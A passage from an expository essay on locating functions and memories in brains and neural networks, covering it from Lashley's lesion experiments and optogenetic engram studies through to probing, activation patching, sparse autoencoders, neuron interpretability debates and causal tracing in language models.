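In 1930 the psychologist Walter Hunter made a more serious objection, that a rat can learn a maze through several senses at once. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* notes that some of Lashley's successors thought he had oversimplified the problem, because even elementary maze learning involves so much. Suppose a rat uses sight, touch, hearing and smell, that each depends on its own patch of cortex, and that losing any one of them adds 100 errors. Destroying one patch then does the same harm wherever the patch is, and destroying two does twice as much. If the rat can partly make up for the first loss with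 its remaining senses, but has less to fall back on after each further loss, errors will also rise faster than the size of the lesion. Lashley could therefore have arrived at both of his principles by studying a brain in which every function had its own place.

Lashley had some evidence against this explanation. He reported that trained rats still ran a maze correctly after he and a colleague had cut the sensory paths in the spinal cord and, once the rats were facing the right way, removed outside cues. This suggests that a trained rat can run the maze without step-by-step guidance from its senses, but not that it learned the maze without them. A better test, which he reported in 1943, used rats that were already blind when they learned a maze. They lost the habit after he removed their visual cortex, so that area must have had some function other than vision. The finding is evidence against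 assigning one sense to each area, but it doesn't show that all areas are interchangeable.

Lashley's alternative was an explanation by organisation. Rats that had learned to recognise white shapes on black still recognised them when he reversed the brightness or replaced the solid shapes with outlines. They did so even when the new image fell on different retinal cells, so the habit couldn't depend on exciting the same cells each time. Lashley compared the cortex to an electric sign, where the letters move although the lamps stay still. *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* reproduces a 1950 passage in which he joked that the evidence seemed to prove that "learning is just not possible". He never found out how patterns of activity in the cortex could store a habit.

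### Switching on a memory

Lashley admitted in 1930 that his results had two possible explanations. Either no cells were specialised for a habit, or the specialised cells were scattered so evenly that every lesion of a given size destroyed about the same number. Cutting out tissue can't distinguish between these explanations because it removes every cell in the area. A researcher would have to target the cells that took part in learning without affecting their neighbours.

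In 2012, Xu Liu and colleagues used light to reactivate cells that had been active while mice received a shock. The cells were in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* explains the technique. When a nerve cell becomes active, it switches on a gene called c-fos. In these mice, the same switch also starts production of a protein that can turn on a second gene, which produces a channel that lets blue light activate the cell. An antibiotic, doxycycline, blocks the protein. The experimenters stop giving the drug shortly before they put the mouse in a box and shock its feet, so that cells active during the shock acquire the channel. They then give the drug again to prevent further tagging. Later they place the mouse in a different box, where it has no reason to be afraid,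 and shine blue light on the tagged cells. The mouse freezes, as frightened mice do.

Other experiments have ruled out simpler explanations of the freezing. In *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory in hippocampal dentate gyrus*, a 2018 study with the same design, light did not increase freezing in mice whose tagged cells lacked the light-sensitive channel. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes mice that received shocks at 17 days old and no longer showed the fear as adults. Shining light on the tagged cells brought the fear back. It did not cause fear in mice that had been in the same box at the same age without shocks, although they had just as many tagged cells. The effect therefore depends on what was happening to the mouse when those cells were active, and not just on how many of them the light turns on.

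This is good evidence against Lashley's claim that memory is not a function of individual cells. Neuroscientists call the cells that hold a memory, or the change in them, an engram. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reports that silencing tagged cells in the dentate gyrus also weakens recall. This shows that the mouse normally uses these cells for recall, and that the light isn't just producing the same behaviour artificially.

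Part of the memory may be stored outside the dentate gyrus. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* raises the possibility that the tagged cells represent the box and activate cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, that store the link between the box and the shock. If so, the light starts recall in one place, but part of what the mouse recalls is stored in another. Factors other than location also matter. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, reviewed work in which experimenters created a false memory by tagging cells while a mouse explored a harmless box, then switching those cells on while shocking the mouse somewhere else. The mouse later feared the harmless box. The procedure worked with cells in the dentate gyrus but not with cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. Timing may be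 part of the reason, since an earlier study had found that stimulating tagged CA1 cells at the standard rate of 20 pulses a second did not produce recall effectively.

Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, looked for the cells of one fear memory across the whole mouse brain. They examined 247 regions for cells that were active when the mouse learned and again when it remembered, and judged that 117 of the regions probably held part of the memory. They then used light to test some of these regions, and produced freezing from several that nobody had previously connected with such memories. The mice froze more when a drug switched on tagged cells in several regions together than when it switched them on in only one.

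The number 117 is an estimate, since a cell that stores nothing can be active at both times because it detects the box or prepares the mouse to freeze. Still, the memory seems to be distributed differently from how Lashley proposed, because it belongs to particular cells in many places. For the separate-part claim, the part is these cells, which make up less than the whole brain but don't form a single region. These experiments don't rule out that other memories use some of the same cells.

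### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists usually can't check whether their methods give the right answer, because nobody knows in detail how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried these methods on a machine that engineers understand, the processor in an early Atari games console. They used an exact simulation of the chip, which has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

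To imitate lesions, they forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damage to 1,565 transistors made no difference, damage to 1,560 stopped all three games, damage to 200 stopped two, and damage to 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A neuroscientist with no other information might say that a transistor was for Donkey Kong if damaging it stopped only that game.

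No transistor is specialised for a game. Each helps with a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any program may use. Suppose Donkey Kong has to do a certain kind of subtraction before showing its first frame and the other two games don't. A transistor needed only for that subtraction would then look like a Donkey Kong transistor. It might even pass Craver's test for a component, since damaging it stops the game and running the game changes the transistor's activity. But someone who knew only this could not explain how the game works or predict whether a fourth game would survive the same damage.

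Recording from the chip was also misleading. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the pixel the console had just displayed, much as some nerve cells respond most strongly to a certain brightness or angle. They knew from the chip's design that these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness.

Functions in the chip do have locations. Engineers explain the chip with modules such as registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which combines them, and they can point to each one. The lesions failed to reveal these locations because the experimenters tried to locate the wrong functions. Running a game takes the whole chip and a program, whereas a single module does addition. Jonas and Kording say that they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation and damaged it while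 it did so. Brains differ from chips in many ways, and losing a single nerve cell usually does an animal no harm, but neuroscientists also have to choose which functions to try to locate.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues argued that this choice should come from careful study of behaviour before anyone looks at the brain. One of their examples is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey grasps an object and when it watches someone else do so. Many scientists inferred that monkeys use these cells to understand other people's actions. Krakauer and colleagues objected that the scientists had drawn this conclusion from the cells' activity without first using behaviour to establish what the monkeys understood, or what would count as understanding.

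A study of Parkinson's disease by Pietro Mazzoni, Anna Hristova and Krakauer (2007) shows how behavioural experiments can change what researchers look for in the brain. People with the disease move slowly. When asked to reach for targets at set speeds, patients could move as fast and as accurately as healthy people, but they needed more attempts to produce the required number of fast movements. The experimenters concluded that the patients could still move fast, but that their brains had become less likely to produce the effort needed. Researchers who inferred from the patients' slowness that the damaged cells normally provide speed would therefore have looked for the wrong function, however good their recordings were.

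### The brain-wide map

Until recently, different laboratories recorded from different regions while animals did different tasks, so it was hard to tell whether a signal was confined to one region or whether nobody had looked elsewhere. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from across the mouse brain during a single task, made by the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups in Europe and the United States. Twelve laboratories inserted fine recording probes 699 times into 139 mice and reached 279 brain areas. The headline total of 621,733 neurons includes signals from clusters of cells that the software couldn't separate. The software clearly isolated 75,708 single neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them in 201 regions.

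On each trial a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a small wheel with its front paws. The mouse received water for a correct choice, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. The trained mice chose correctly about 81 per cent of the time.

Some signals were much more widespread than others. In the first tenth of a second after the patch appeared, only 0.5 per cent of neurons distinguished left from right once the analysis controlled for the mouse's choice and other related variables. These neurons were most common in visual areas but also appeared elsewhere. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, the activity of about 4 per cent of neurons varied with the coming choice, and many of these neurons were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. The hindbrain and cerebellum were more surprising,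 because many earlier studies of such decisions had focused on the midbrain, the cortex or the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The speed of the wheel could be read from activity in 163 of the 201 regions, and nearly every region responded differently to correct and incorrect answers.

Meshulam and colleagues go too far when they conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour. A recording can show that a region carries information about a choice, but not that the mouse needs the region to choose. They accept that some of the choice signals may be copies of a movement command, sent to other regions by the part of the brain preparing the movement. They also cite earlier experiments in which silencing a region that carried a decision signal hardly affected behaviour, though another region may have taken over.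 Licking complicates the reward signals, because a mouse licks up the water it has just earned, and activity in many regions rose and fell about ten times a second in time with the licking. Someone would have to silence regions one after another during the same task to find out how many the mouse needs.

Newer probes record from more of the brain at once, so researchers need not combine recordings from different animals and days. In a July preprint, *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two probes, with 3,072 recording channels in total, in mice trained to lick in complex sequences. They could read details of the movements from more than 20 regions and trace where and when signals of a decision to move emerged. Like the map, these recordings show where information is present but not where the animal needs it.

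### Cells and connections, or movement through a state space

If a choice involves thousands of cells in dozens of regions, it isn't obvious what an explanation of it should describe. David Barack and John Krakauer (2021), in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain*, contrast two answers. In the first, named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, neuroscientists explain a behaviour by identifying particular neurons, what each one computes and which others it connects to. In the second, named after John Hopfield, who studied networks that settle into stable patterns, they describe how the activity of a whole population changes over time, and a particular cell's contribution may not matter much. Barack and Krakauer think the second view is more promising for cognition.

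A state space represents the activity of a population of neurons as a point, with one dimension for each neuron's firing rate. With two neurons, one rate gives the point's horizontal position and the other its vertical position, and the point traces a path as the rates change. A space for a thousand neurons has a thousand dimensions and can't be drawn, but distances in it are calculated the same way. Meshulam and colleagues used these distances to measure how much a region's activity differed before left and right turns of the wheel. Suppose two neurons fire at 10 and 4 spikes a second before a left turn, and at 4 and 12 before a right turn. The rates differ by 6 and 8, so the points are √(6² + 8²) = 10 apart. Dividing by the square root of the number of neurons, so that large and small regions can be compared, gives about 7 spikes a second.

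They calculated this distance in steps of 20 milliseconds. In the primary visual cortex, the paths for left and right patches separated about 42 milliseconds after the patch appeared and soon came together again. In parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, the separation began later, at 100 to 120 milliseconds, and grew gradually. The paths for left and right choices separated most in a hindbrain region called the gigantocellular reticular nucleus, where the distance kept growing until the wheel moved. The analysis shows when a population begins to distinguish two choices, even if no single cell does so reliably, but it doesn't explain how the population reaches a choice.

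Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues (2013) came closer to an explanation of that kind. Monkeys watched dots that differed in colour and direction of movement, and a cue told them which of the two to judge. Recordings from the frontal cortex contained both kinds of information whichever one the monkey was using, so the brain was not blocking the irrelevant kind before it got there. The researchers then trained an artificial network to do the same task. In this network, position along a line of possible states recorded the evidence so far for one choice or the other. Each new piece of evidence, about colour or movement, pushed the state off the line, and the cue changed how it returned. After relevant evidence the state returned to a point further along the line, and after irrelevant evidence it returned to roughly where it had been. No unit in the network had the job of blocking irrelevant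 evidence, and the same units dealt with colour, movement and choice.

This is an explanation by organisation, at least of the artificial network. Activity in the monkeys' neurons followed similar paths, so it is a good hypothesis about monkeys too. The explanation also depends partly on location, because the experimenters could rule out earlier filtering only by recording in a particular part of the brain and finding the irrelevant information there.

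A description of a population of cells can be as misleading as a description of a single cell. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the chip's transistors to six patterns that changed over time. One followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the chip, but finding them did little to explain how it processes information. Mante and colleagues had an advantage because they had designed a task that required the monkeys to select one kind of evidence and ignore another, so they knew which computation the paths had to carry out.

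Finding that damage to a region stops a behaviour doesn't settle which view is right, because damage removes particular cells and disrupts the population at the same time. A better test would push the population's activity in different directions while stimulating the same number of cells each time. If the second view is right, the effect on the animal's choice should depend mainly on the direction of the push, and stimulating different sets of cells should have the same effect when it shifts the population's activity in the same direction.

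## What does it take to show that a state is located somewhere in a neural network?

The evidence needed to show that a state is located somewhere in a neural network depends on what "located" means. It can mean that someone can read the state from a few of the network's units, that changing those units' activations changes what the network does, or that changing a few of the network's weights changes the information it stores. A state can be located in one sense but not another, so researchers who seem to disagree about where a model stores something have sometimes run different tests.

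### Reading, interfering and rewriting

Researchers test whether a state can be read from a layer by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. To test whether a layer of a language model registers that a text is about cats, for example, they run the model on a few thousand texts, half of them about cats, and record the layer's activations. They then adjust the probe's weights until it separates the two groups, and check it on new texts. Most probes are linear, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, the direction for "cat" across three neurons is (0.8, 0, 0.35). With those weights, activations of 2, 1 and 1 score 1.95, while activations of 0.2, 3 and 0.4 score 0.3, so a threshold of 1 separates them. The same article points out that a probe like this teaches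 us very little about how a model would answer a difficult question in veterinary medicine.

A more powerful probe can find things that the network never computed. Suppose two neurons hold x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. No weighted sum with a threshold can determine whether x and y differ, but a probe with a few neurons of its own can learn to. If it succeeds, the comparison may happen only in the probe. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested a control in which the same kind of probe is trained on labels randomly assigned to words. A probe that learns those labels too can memorise arbitrary labels, so its success with the real ones proves little about the network.

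Researchers use ablation or activation patching to test whether units affect a network's behaviour. In ablation, they replace a unit's activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the unit's average. The choice of value can affect the result. If a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, setting it to zero gives the next layer a value it never received in training. The network may then perform much worse even if the variation between 9 and 11 carried no information.

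Activation patching uses two runs of the network. A good language model continues "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" with "Anna". If the second sentence begins with "Anna" instead, the model answers "Ben". Researchers can copy one attention head's activations from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "Anna", the head carries something about who is giving the coin away. Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here call for a person's name, so the experiment won't show which parts of the model determine that the next word should be a name.

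Researchers test whether a place is good for editing by changing its weights and checking that the network's knowledge changes as intended and nothing else does. A successful edit is weak evidence about where the knowledge was before. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 in one layer and by 3 in the next, and so by 6 overall. Doubling either weight makes it multiply by 12, although neither weight alone stored the 6. In language models too, the best layer for rewriting a fact is often not the layer where patching has the largest effect.

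### Three small networks

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to carry two features, a and b. It adds a to both neurons, but it adds b to neuron 1 and subtracts it from neuron 2. With a scaling factor of √2, the activations are

a(1, 1)/√2 + b(1, −1)/√2

Neuron 1 therefore carries (a + b)/√2 and neuron 2 carries (a − b)/√2. The next layer reads a by adding the two activations and dividing by √2, and reads b by subtracting them and dividing by √2. If an experimenter silences neuron 1, the readout of a becomes (a − b)/2. If the experimenter removes the direction (1, 1) instead, a disappears and b is unharmed. With a = 6 and b = 2, the readouts are:

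| Change | Readout of a | Readout of b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| Silence neuron 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Silence neuron 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove direction (1, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| Remove direction (1, −1) | 6 | 0 |

An experimenter who treats neurons as the units will find a and b spread over the layer and mixed together, while one who treats directions as the units will find that each has its own location. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is more useful here because the next layer uses the values along those two directions.

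Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose two units carry the same signal, 0 or 1, and an output unit comes on if either of them is on. Silencing either one alone changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests units one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Patching gives the right answer in this case, because copying an active value into just one unit, in a run where the signal is off, turns the output on. But if the output needs both units, silencing either one turns it off, while patching only one does nothing.

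Testing units in pairs would reveal the redundancy if there were only two copies, but there might be three, and a layer of 1,000 neurons already has 499,500 pairs. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2023) found this kind of redundancy when they studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like the one about the coin. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, some of which copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated those, other heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying.

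A probe can also succeed where ablation has no effect. If a unit copies the network's input but has no outgoing weight, a probe can read the input from it perfectly, yet silencing it does not affect the rest of the network. The transistors in Jonas and Kording's games console that followed the screen's brightness were similar.

Patching may not expose such a unit if the experimenter patches directions. Suppose the unit with no outgoing weight is D, and another unit, E, has an outgoing weight but is always at zero. The experimenter patches along the direction that combines D and E equally, from a run with input 1 into a run with input 0. This raises both units by ½. E passes its ½ on, and the output changes. The direction seems to carry the input and affect the output, although D has no influence and E normally carries nothing. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2024) described illusions of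 this kind in language models. Others have disputed some of their conclusions, but the example shows that a successful intervention can use a route that the network itself never uses.

### More features than neurons

In the two-neuron network, someone who knows the right directions can separate the features completely. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks often store more features than they have neurons, so the features' directions overlap and complete separation is impossible.

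Three features fit into two neurons if their directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readouts along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, the result is 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first and second features are both active at strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears half as strong as it is. The arrangement therefore works well if features are rarely active together. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then when one feature is active, at least one other is active only about 2 per cent of the time.

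Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how small trained networks fit more features into three neurons as the features become rarer, going from four features to as many as eight. A friend warned its author not to expect such neat arrangements in GPT-4.

If the hypothesis is true, even an experimenter who knows a feature's direction can't remove that feature without affecting others. For example, deleting the direction (1, 0) from the three-feature layer removes the first feature but also weakens the other two from 1 to 0.75.

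Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the features. The autoencoder approximates a list of activations, h, by a sum of learned directions dᵢ, each with a strength fᵢ that is never negative. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the original activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them inactive, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

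The method caught on after Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. The model's neurons were much harder to interpret. The median neuron scored 0 on the study's scale from 0 to 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The next year, Anthropic reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread that it had applied the same approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

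Doubts about the method soon followed. The penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn features other than those the network uses. Suppose the first and second features above usually occur together. Describing them separately adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, but their sum, (0.5, 0.87), has a length of 1, so a single composite feature adds only 1. An autoencoder may therefore learn "red triangle" where the network has "red" and "triangle". Sparse autoencoders also produce features that do well on common measures of interpretability when trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This is possibly because the text already has structure that a random network preserves. *Methodological disaster zone* also reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, which tests methods for detecting concepts in a model and steering its output.

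Some researchers went back to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary neurons (those outside its attention heads) are as sparse a set of units as an autoencoder's features. If so, tracing a behaviour through the original network need not produce a more complicated circuit than using an autoencoder.

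### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known case against locating states in individual neurons came from InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it as having unrelated functions. Cammarata said they had been wrong in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026.

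He now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The pool tables support the new reading, because nobody would predict them from the label "cats and cars". Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata has since revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they share.

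Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that he and Olah had used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They had thought the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. But no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. When he retrained the network with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, almost every neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been before.

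Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role expands during training to cover related text. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other mixtures came from poor tools. He found a neuron that fired on "pr" but also on apparently random strings in web addresses. When decoded, the strings were words containing "pr".

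The essay's figures are for language models. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI counted only about 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable. The Hindustan Times reports that, with the help of modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For the newer model Qwen3-32B, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. His preliminary estimate is that about 90 per cent of these poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

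With 500 neurons, the sampling error in the 70 per cent figure is no more than about 4 points either way. The definition of "one main meaning" affects the figure much more. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one calls a single thing. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi, who admires the work, warns that the older and newer figures measure different things, so nobody has shown a jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent.

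Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made the same complaint about the definition. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought that several of the examples still looked like neurons with more than one meaning. The Hindustan Times reports a further objection, that understanding what a neuron does on its own can't guarantee a complete picture. This seems to me the more serious objection for anyone who hopes to explain behaviour by location. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to inspect them all.

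In November, Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, published a technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those blocks at every step, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also examined which parts of the network drive each neuron and which use its output, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons have several meanings.

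AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict where the neuron would fire. This is a better test than asking whether the description sounds right. The second model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, but that is a fairly easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and the prediction is right 95 per cent of the time whether the neuron fires or not. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly pick out 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires, but also 4,995 where it doesn't. Two other results are more impressive. Text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. And when the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, they undid 73 per cent of the damage caused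 by ablating it, where 100 per cent is the most that such a replacement could undo.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they add to a model's output instead of by what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

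The most direct challenge so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a forum post by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026). The group measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched the one block that every token passes through. When that block is counted, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. The group has not yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, but says it will do so next.

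Even if Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent is right and most parts have one job, it doesn't follow that each state is located in one part. An office where everyone has a clear job description may still need several people to produce the annual report. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. If it takes 286,000 neurons to predict one token well, a researcher could understand every one of them and still need to know how they work together.

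### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests claims about how the parts of a network work together. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, pairs each of its variables with some part of the network, and checks whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the idea as a foundation for interpretability in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which compares deep networks to the weather and economies, all systems in which huge numbers of small variables interact.

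Suppose a network sees four shapes and should answer yes if both the left pair and the right pair match, or if neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Given the shapes A A B C, only the left pair matches, so the answer is no. Given D E F F, only the right pair matches, so the answer is again no. A researcher can test whether a particular part of the network holds the result for the left pair by copying that part's activations from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, neither pair would then match, so the answer should change to yes. If the network's answer also changes to yes, this is good evidence that the part holds that result, because neither set of shapes produces a yes by itself. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network gives the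 answer that the algorithm predicts.

The part can also be a set of coordinates computed from a layer's activations, rather than a set of neurons. In distributed alignment search, the researcher trains a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between runs, and converts the result back. The map is normally a linear change of axes. For the layer that mixed a and b, the right map would give a as one coordinate and b as the other, so the researcher could swap a without changing b.

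In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, that each layer can be set to produce any possible output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables.

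If every input leaves a distinct pattern in the layer, a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the pattern, computes the value the algorithm's variable would have, and puts that value in the coordinate to be swapped. After the swap, it converts the coordinates into whatever activations make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The match is then perfect because the map itself contains the algorithm.

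The experimental results were, if anything, more discouraging. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on a version of the matching task that used lists of numbers instead of shapes. With a linear map, accuracy fell in the third layer, which suggested that the results for the pairs were held in the earlier layers. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location vanished. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80 per cent accuracy. Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences like the one about the coin. The algorithm for this task has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear, and a non-linear map matched it perfectly to untrained Pythia models. One other algorithm, for the matching task, never did better than chance with any map,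 which Sutter and colleagues attributed to the map still being too small.

### When several explanations pass

Even with much simpler networks, the usual tests may not pick out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces (sets of directions) of it.

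How much this matters depends on the kind of disagreement. Take a unit deep inside a network that is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high stands for true, the unit computes "and". If low stands for true, it computes "or", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. These descriptions predict the same result for every experiment, even though they sound incompatible, and an engineer could use either. With the two redundant units, however, researchers might disagree about which unit is the circuit, and each could show that their own unit reproduces the behaviour without the other. Both would wrongly predict that silencing their unit in the intact network would stop the behaviour. They would discover the mistake if they tested whether their circuit was complete, as well as whether it was sufficient.

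Restrictions on the map can also rule out explanations. The usual restriction, to linear maps, makes sense because each neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so it can immediately use information that a linear map isolates. A map with eight layers, like the largest that Sutter and colleagues used on Pythia, may do more computation than the network does. Their results partly support the restriction. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's accuracy improved roughly as the model got better at the task, and it came close to matching the algorithm perfectly only at the end of training. The eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, before the model could do the task at all.

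Still, a linear search assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it non-linearly. A linear search would miss that information or locate it in the wrong place. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, and researchers who used probes argued for years over the same question without settling it. A sensible precaution is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If a map does as well there, its success on the trained network can't be evidence of anything the network learned.

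We can also distinguish explanations by how well they generalise. The theorem guarantees that a matching map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. This is a fair reply to the theorem, but a weaker one to the experiments, where the maps succeeded on examples they had not been trained on, even in random networks. Because those examples had the same form as the training ones, a harder test would be to fit the map on one kind of sentence and try it on another, such as one with three people or one where the coin changes hands twice. A map that works like a lookup table would fail this test because it would have no entries for the new kind of sentence.

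Sometimes more than one location passes these tests. If the same variable matches two separate subspaces, and both matches hold on new kinds of input, an experimenter can silence each subspace in turn and then both together to check whether the network normally uses both. If it does, the network has the state in two places, and there is no further fact about which is the real one.

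## Does finding where a language model stores a fact explain how it uses the fact?

Finding where a language model stores a fact explains only part of how the model uses it. An experimenter can restore a lost fact at one place and rewrite it at another without learning how the model gets from a question to an answer. Researchers have learned more when they worked out the model's steps first and then looked for the parts that carry out each one.

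### Tracing the Eiffel Tower

A good language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Each layer has attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons that processes one token at a time. Both add their results to a list of numbers kept for each token, and later layers use this running total. Whatever leads the model to "Paris" could be added at any of several tokens and in any of dozens of layers.

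In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing to search for where a model stores a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They run the model normally and save all its activations. They then run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower" to obscure the subject, and the model usually gets the answer wrong. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore the saved activations at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there. If the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 in the noisy run and 0.5 after the restoration, the restored state has an effect of 0.4, half of the drop caused by the noise. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where the answer can be recovered.

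They averaged such maps over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in this example), recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the neuron blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention accounted for only 1.6. States in the last layers, at the last token of the prompt, also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to answer there.

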